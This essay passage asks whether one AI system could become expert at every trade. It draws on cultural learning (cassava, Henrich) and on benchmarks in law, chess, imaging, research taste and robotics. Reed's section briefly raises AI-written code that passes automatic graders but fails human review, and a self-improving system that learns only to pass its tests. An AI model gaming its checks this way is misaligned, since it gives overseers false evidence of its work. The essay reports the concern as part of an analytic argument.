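Henrich gives the example of cassava, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Bitter varieties release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. This removes nearly all the cyanide.

A sensible person might well have dropped half of these steps, because boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. The remaining cyanide does its damage over years, and the victims have no obvious reason to blame a food their families have always eaten. By Henrich's account, people who used the full method couldn't explain why it worked. They followed it because that was how to prepare cassava, and anyone who demanded a reason for each step would have risked poisoning their family.

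When the Portuguese took cassava to Africa in the seventeenth century, they didn't take the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Many African communities developed effective methods of their own, but cyanide from badly prepared cassava still causes paralysis in some places.

The women could have dictated the steps, so their knowledge was not tacit in every sense. But they couldn't have derived the method, because they didn't know the chemistry, and it would have been hard to learn by trial and error, because the results took too long to appear. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition were missing, yet the tradition worked. Some knowledge may therefore exist only because a whole society kept practising something whose benefits no individual could see.

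Maxime Derex and colleagues produced a small version of this in an experiment published in 2019. Students adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, each seeing the previous student's last two settings. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later students understood the physics no better than the first. In another version, students also passed on their theories of how the wheel worked. The theories were often incomplete, and they discouraged the next student from trying anything that didn't fit. Judd's experiment didn't show this danger of explicit knowledge because his boys had been given a correct theory.

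The best evidence that copying comes first is a comparison of children with apes. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but they got about twice as many of the social tasks right. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone else. The apes were watching a human, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Adults would presumably beat chimpanzees at everything, but they would have had years of learning from other people.

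Hanson agrees with Henrich about this. He told AI Impacts that our ancestors probably needed only modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling their hands. Once these were good enough for skills to accumulate across generations, the rest of what people learned to do came from culture. But chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn human trades, so the improvements were still necessary. People's ability to learn from culture must depend on something in the human brain.

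### Whether mastering one part of the world opens the rest

Many of Yudkowsky's readers call themselves rationalists, though they are not the people Oakeshott had in mind. In an online argument about what had gone wrong with their movement, one critic said they had hoped to work everything out from consistent thinking and contact with the world. This would succeed if the world were mostly homogeneous, so that mastering one part made the rest easy to learn, but the critic thought it was mostly inhomogeneous. For example, everything is made of matter, but learning physics doesn't teach anyone how to run a company.

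A defender of the rationalists accepted that excelling in any field takes tricks specific to that field, but he thought people find those tricks through consistent thinking and contact with the world. The critic objected that nobody has contact with every field, and listed farming, policing, war and making computer chips. The defender replied that farming is part of the same reality as everything else, and that he could watch farmers, read about their methods and run his own experiments.

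The two were partly talking about different things. The critic is right that nobody can derive farming from physics, and research on far transfer suggests that skill at one doesn't bring much skill at the other. The defender is right that the same person can learn both, and a general method gives that person a way into every trade. But the method doesn't make any trade quick to learn. What the defender describes is close to a farming apprenticeship, which takes years, and the learner would then have to do the same for policing.

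Because life is short, the time it takes to learn trades limits a person nearly as much as being unable to learn them. It need not limit a machine as much. If each trade takes five years to learn, one person would need 50,000 years to learn 10,000 of them one after another. Ten thousand copies of a machine could learn them in five years, provided that each copy had access to its trade and somebody could combine what they learned.

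### A machine that has read everything

If a machine absorbed everything people have ever written, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Henrich would all expect it to be versatile, but for different reasons, and they would expect it to fail at different tasks.

| | Why people are versatile | What to expect from a machine that has read everything | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | They have a general ability to think | If it has that ability, it should also do well in trades that people have written little about | Its skill never extends far beyond what it has read |
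| Hanson | They have a great many particular tools | It should be good where there is plenty of useful text and poor where there isn't, and should improve bit by bit | One change in design makes it much better at everything |
| Henrich | They learn from an accumulated culture | It should gain a large part of human skill at once, but not what people pass on only by showing each other | It masters crafts that nobody has described or demonstrated to it |

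The critic of the rationalists explained language models in a way that fits the views of Hanson and Henrich. Models seem to have learned a very wide range of skills by learning to predict text, but that text already contained examples of those skills. A model might be filling in gaps between a huge variety of examples, rather than extending one general ability to new kinds of problem. If so, its range of skills is not good evidence that one general ability is enough to master every skill.

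In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) similarly describes generative AI as finding and combining, by formula, what people have already written. He thinks much of human culture is formulaic too, so he doesn't mean this as an insult. He calls the result mechanised tradition, which fits Farrell and colleagues' comparison between large models and print.

But combining traditions can produce something that none of them contained. *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), an article from the investment firm Baillie Gifford, describes an idea from Michael Muthukrishna, a former student of Henrich's. He thinks AI could search all of human culture for patterns that neither individuals nor their traditions would have found. Fable's part in the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture may have been a discovery of this kind. Yudkowsky could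 count it as a sign of general thinking. Henrich could reply that mathematicians had spent centuries developing and writing down the methods, and that human mathematicians also rely on such inherited methods to make discoveries.

Results like that don't settle the argument, because reading may be how a model acquires a general ability to think. A better test would use trades that hardly appear in the written record. If a model needed about as much practice to learn them as to learn well-documented trades, its ability would seem to be general. If it needed far more, most of its apparent versatility probably came from the text.

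The cassava and seal examples show how much a machine might learn from the record. Anthropologists have written down the Tukanoan method, and chemists have explained how cyanide forms in the roots. A machine that had read both could tell a cook which steps she must not skip and why, which the people who kept the tradition going couldn't do. It could also describe the seal hunt in detail, including the wisp of down. But reading Henrich doesn't teach anyone what a breathing hole smells like when a seal still uses it. To learn that, the machine would need a suitable sensor and many holes to practise on.

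## One AI system compared with specialists

Developers have built specialist AI systems for law, chess, radiology and many other fields, though not for some practical skills, such as hunting seals. A single system with expert-level skill in everything would have to do these jobs about as well as the specialist systems do. General-purpose models already do so in some fields but not in others.

### A version for lawyers

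In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model. OpenAI also has a configuration of the model for lawyers, called Astra for Law. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports how both did on a test of legal assignments, in which a model has to find the relevant facts in a set of documents, apply them to a detailed brief and produce work that meets every requirement. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's general model, Claude Fable 5.2, and Astra for Law scored higher still.

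The specialist won, but it consists mostly of the general model. The same is true of Bridgewater's financial model, which began as a general one. Specialists built from scratch or on last year's general model are in a weaker position.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by Ahmed El-Kishky and colleagues, describes how a general model at OpenAI outscored a specialist one. OpenAI had adapted a general model, o1, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers gave this specialist, o1-ioi, extra training in coding and a procedure they had designed by hand. For each part of a problem, it wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and chose which to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. A newer general model, o3, later tackled the same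 problems without the procedure and scored about 396, enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

This is good evidence that hand-made procedures go out of date quickly. It is weaker evidence that being general helped, because o3 was newer and had been trained more on coding. A specialist built on o3 might have beaten o3.

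### Proteins, chess and X-rays

Specialists have a more lasting advantage where the work isn't mainly language, or where a narrow program can do a huge amount of calculation efficiently. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, meets both conditions. It compares the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds. In a 2020 contest, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. To find a protein's shape, a general model will normally run a program like AlphaFold rather than work out the shape itself.

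In chess the gap was enormous when general models played a public tournament in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won it, and Magnus Carlsen put its strength at a rating of about 1200, which is that of a modest amateur. Stockfish, a free chess program, is above 3500. On the usual formula, a player who is *D* points weaker can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, so a gap of 2,300 points gives about one point in every 560,000 games. Newer models presumably play better, but they would have to improve a great deal to catch up.

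The evidence on medical imaging is harder to compare because general models and specialist software were tested on different scans. In a 2025 test with 50 difficult scans, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's best general model, 30%. Within months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better than the trainees. A more realistic trial in Sweden screened more than 100,000 women for breast cancer, either with or without specialist software. Radiologists who used the software found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. These results don't show which kind of system would read a mammogram better, but a hospital would have much better grounds for trusting the specialist software.

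### Whether models have a general factor

Across AI models, scores on different tests have so far largely risen and fallen together, as people's do, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel saw no reason to expect this of machines. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the dimension that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Models that were high on the first dimension tended to do well on everything. The second separated models good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and hard mathematics from those with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were so high on this second dimension that Burnham called it "Claudiness".

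The main dimension need not be a single ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading ability would correlate strongly with throwing ability because older children are better at both. Newer models likewise tend to have been trained with more computing power and more data on every subject. A fairer test would be whether extra training in law also improves performance in medicine among models of the same size and age.

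An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest overall but did badly at software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

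### Uneven skill within one job

A model's performance can vary within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents, models that work through computer tasks on their own, finish tasks for the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

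Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A human engineer who could tell that a training run was going wrong would probably be able to start one as well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports results for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

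Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. The rise since March could therefore overstate or understate the models' progress. A low rate for one kind of task could also be partly due to people giving agents harder tasks of that kind.

Agents can be very useful despite the gaps. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) describes a poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models. One said an agent had supplied key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change.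 Some complained that agents lack "research taste", meaning a sense of which ideas are worth trying.

### Judging research before anyone does it

Research taste is a good test of tacit skill, since experienced scientists often have strong opinions about proposals but find those opinions hard to justify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share them. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model must identify which one that researcher preferred.

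Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get about 77% right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and the rest did about as well as guessing. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after Fable 5 and were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Claude had written each proposal in reply to a question, and models erred partly because they dwelt on how well it answered that question, which the instructions told judges not to do. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. The order of the proposals also affected the models' answers.

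The researchers weren't very consistent either, agreeing 53% of the time before they talked to one another, which is little better than chance. A reader who commented on an online copy of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also has no record of which proposals would have led to good research. Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't develop reliable intuition without feedback, so a model that fails this test may lack a skill, or may just lack the researchers' shared preferences.

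Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight problems in AI research. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that the model's own coding ability wouldn't affect the score. The model saw the results of each experiment before deciding what to try next. Sherburn measures taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human expert on each task, although the margin of error runs from slightly less computing than the expert to about a quarter as much.

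Evidence from other fields is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the researchers' topics much more often than their approaches. This measure would count an original idea as a mismatch, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave their lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared.

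Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder test, in which two research teams gave AI agents the research questions from their unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The teams found some of the agents' early ideas impressive, but the agents dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data, and never changed course again. Both teams rejected the resulting papers. There were only two projects, and the teams knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have affected their judgment, but the agents had also stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

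### One model for many robots

All of these tasks take place on a screen. The somatic part of a trade also requires a general system to control a body. In November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models direct a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, as Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The models wrote code to move the robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted them in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

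All nine models could steer the robot around a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main problem was grasping. Whenever the robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms.

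Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots.

Those specialist systems, usually called robot models, produce movements directly instead of writing code. Developers typically start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. At each moment the model receives the camera images, an instruction such as "put the plate in the sink" and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs the next second or so of movement, and training brings this closer to what the human operator did. To train a single network on robots with different numbers of joints, such as 7 and 18, developers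 can fill up the shorter list of joint values with zeros.

In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions to test whether robots can learn from one another's experience. In laboratories with little data, a model trained on the whole pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's own method. In laboratories with plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained only on the local robot's data, and only a much larger model gained from the pool.

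In 2025 Toyota Research Institute compared general robot models with control programs that each learned a single task from scratch. After fine-tuning on a task, the general models usually did better, and they needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. Without fine-tuning, their advantage was much less consistent. So training on other tasks mostly helped the general models learn new ones more easily.

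Skill learned in some homes also carries over to others, at least for simple chores. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0.5 model in about 100 homes and then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It did about as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes, though it still made mistakes. Over 97% of the examples in its main phase of training came from other sources, such as other robots and web images. Without the web data, the model was worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of object.

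Robots are still much slower than people at fine work. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve improved the software between the model and the arms, the model succeeded every time, in a median of 4 minutes, while a person would need a few seconds.

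### How skills get in each other's way

The robot pool helped some laboratories and not others because learning one task can make a model better or worse at another. Researchers call the harmful effect negative transfer.

Suppose a network stores a single number, *k*, for how many minutes to knead. Bread needs 10 minutes and shortcrust pastry needs 1, because longer kneading makes pastry tough. If *k* starts at 0, practice at either job raises it, and both products improve. Once *k* passes 1, more practice at bread spoils the pastry. With equal practice at both, training minimises

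(*k* − 10)² + (*k* − 1)²

and *k* settles at 5.5, which is bad for both. In general, a small training step on task A changes the error on task B by about

−η ∇*L*(A) · ∇*L*(B)

where the dot product is positive if both tasks would push the parameters in roughly the same direction and negative if they would push in opposite ones.

The network could avoid the conflict by storing two numbers and using the recipe to select the right one. So interference often happens because a model is too small or can't identify which task it is doing. In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained models to read many languages. Adding languages at first improved results for those with little text. But as they went from 7 languages to 100 without enlarging the model, average accuracy on a comprehension test fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. A bigger model recovered some of the loss.

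Many large models reduce interference with a design called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain several small networks, the "experts", and a router that scores each one for every piece of text. Only the highest-scoring experts do any work, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores:

output = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the chosen experts

Here *x* is the input, *E*ᵢ is an expert and *g*ᵢ is its share. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, had eight experts in each layer and ran two at a time, so it used about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one piece of text.

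Nobody assigns subjects to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. When Mistral's researchers checked which experts handled texts on biology, philosophy and other topics, they found hardly any division by subject. The experts seemed to respond more to grammar and layout, such as the indentation in code. This may still be the sort of internal specialisation that Goldfeder and colleagues concede could let a generalist compete, but it doesn't resemble the way people specialise in different trades.

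### Where one system ends

A mixture of experts is clearly one system, because its developers train all the parts together and none of them works alone. The case is less clear when a company keeps one general model and fine-tunes a variant for each trade. The variants need not take up much space. In a method that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the original parameters stay fixed and training adjusts only a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a typical add-on has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many. Add-ons for 10,000 trades would take up about 39 times as much space as the original table, while full copies would take up 10,000 times as much.

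A model can also hand work to separate programs or to other AI agents. A model that runs Stockfish will beat any grandmaster, even if it plays chess poorly on its own.

| Arrangement | Where the skill at baking is | Whether it can draw on other skills while baking |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Spread over shared parameters | Yes, though skills may interfere |
| Mixture of experts | In whichever experts the router picks | Yes, because the router chooses again for each piece of text |
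| Fine-tuned variants | In the original model and the bakery add-on | Only on what the original model knew |
| A model with tools or other agents | Partly or wholly in the tool | Only through messages |

For someone who wants bread or a contract, any of these could count as one system, provided it sends each job to the right part and detects when that part fails. A model that runs Stockfish meets this condition easily because chess positions are easy to recognise. Medicine is harder because a rash can come from a liver problem, which a system that sends every rash to its skin specialist will miss.

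A model's skill also depends on what it is connected to. Robocurve doubled the success rate with the bottles without changing the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Likewise, the humanoid's balance came from a separate controller, not the language model. It could still count as a skill of the whole system, just as a person's balance counts as their own even though it depends largely on parts of the brain they have no insight into.

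### Whether every trade needs its own practice

Most of the successes in this comparison involved plenty of practice at the task or at something close to it. Tom Reed thinks this is no accident. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against the idea that once AI can do AI research by itself, a data centre full of AI researchers will quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

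1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies have plenty of writing *about* most kinds of work but few records of the work itself.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because the developers can't check them against the real task, and because some of the information depends on what other people will want or do.
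5. So AI will become superhuman in most fields only after people have put it to work in them.

Programming is an exception to premise 2, since the code that people publish is the work itself. For most other jobs, Reed says, training a model on text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude can write convincing advice about the game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. In support of premise 4, Reed notes that on one popular benchmark, human software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept. A system that improves itself against such tests may only get better at passing them. The title therefore refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The second half of premise 4 is Hayek's point that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act.

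Premise 1 is too strong if it means that a model needs long practice in every field. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in a shorthand of its own and used them to plan its moves. Fable 5.2's success with robots also suggests that skill can transfer to tasks a model hasn't trained for. But the games have exact rules, and a player can see at once whether a move worked. The laundry results fit Reed's view better. The models had presumably read thousands of descriptions of loading a washing machine, but five practice runs were still not enough.

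Premise 3 is right about a model shut in a data centre. But a model working in a bakery gets new examples every day, and learning quickly from them matters a great deal. Reed doubts that AI researchers could invent a much better way of learning on the job without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems plausible, but they wouldn't need every trade, only enough variety to tell a good method from a bad one.

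A defender of the general system can accept Reed's conclusion and reply that machines practise differently from people. Put copies of one model in 1,000 bakeries. Each copy works out how its mistakes should change the parameters, and the developer averages these corrections and applies the result to all the copies:

θ ← θ − η × (∇*L*₁ + ∇*L*₂ + … + ∇*L*₁₀₀₀) / 1000

In a week, the copies do about 19 years of baking in total, and when one burns a loaf, they all learn from it. A human apprentice can't gain other apprentices' hands-on experience in this way.

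However, practicing in parallel doesn't make results arrive sooner. A thousand copies working for one week in July would learn nothing about how the dough behaves in January, and a thousand diplomats would find out no sooner than one which treaties last. Averaging the copies' corrections can also cause negative transfer. If dough needs less water in Osaka than in Denver, the average correction suits neither city unless the model learns to account for location.

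The bakers would also have to let the copies in and share the results. Reed expects companies that hold such records to gain bargaining power, and thinks AI companies may decide to take over whole lines of business instead. Reed admits hoping that the argument is right, since a slower spread would give people more warning. If it is right, there are limits on how fast and how secretly a general system could appear, but the argument doesn't rule out one system eventually learning every trade in which people can learn from results.

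### Why one mind may need to know a lot

Even if specialists are often as good or better, and a general model can call on them, having all the knowledge in one place can still be useful, partly because the solution to a problem often lies in a different field from the problem. Matsushita's machine made poor bread until the engineers put ribs inside the case. Someone who knew only baking or only machines might have tried better flour or a stronger motor instead. Likewise, an engineer designing a medical scanner may find that the cheapest way to make up for a weak sensor is a better algorithm, or that the doctors never needed such sharp pictures.

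Specialists can exchange messages, and teams of them design aircraft that no single person fully understands. But they have to know what to ask, and visitors to the laser laboratories Collins studied often didn't. A model that directs a hundred specialist agents could have the same problem.

This is an argument for broad working knowledge, not for being the best at everything. A good scanner designer may be worse at optics than the optics specialist and worse at programming than the programmer. A general model with a decent grasp of every field, and specialist tools for the hardest parts, might therefore be as useful for design as one that had mastered every field. Even a decent grasp may take some practice, though. Matsushita's engineers were already experts on machines, but they still went to the hotel to knead dough.
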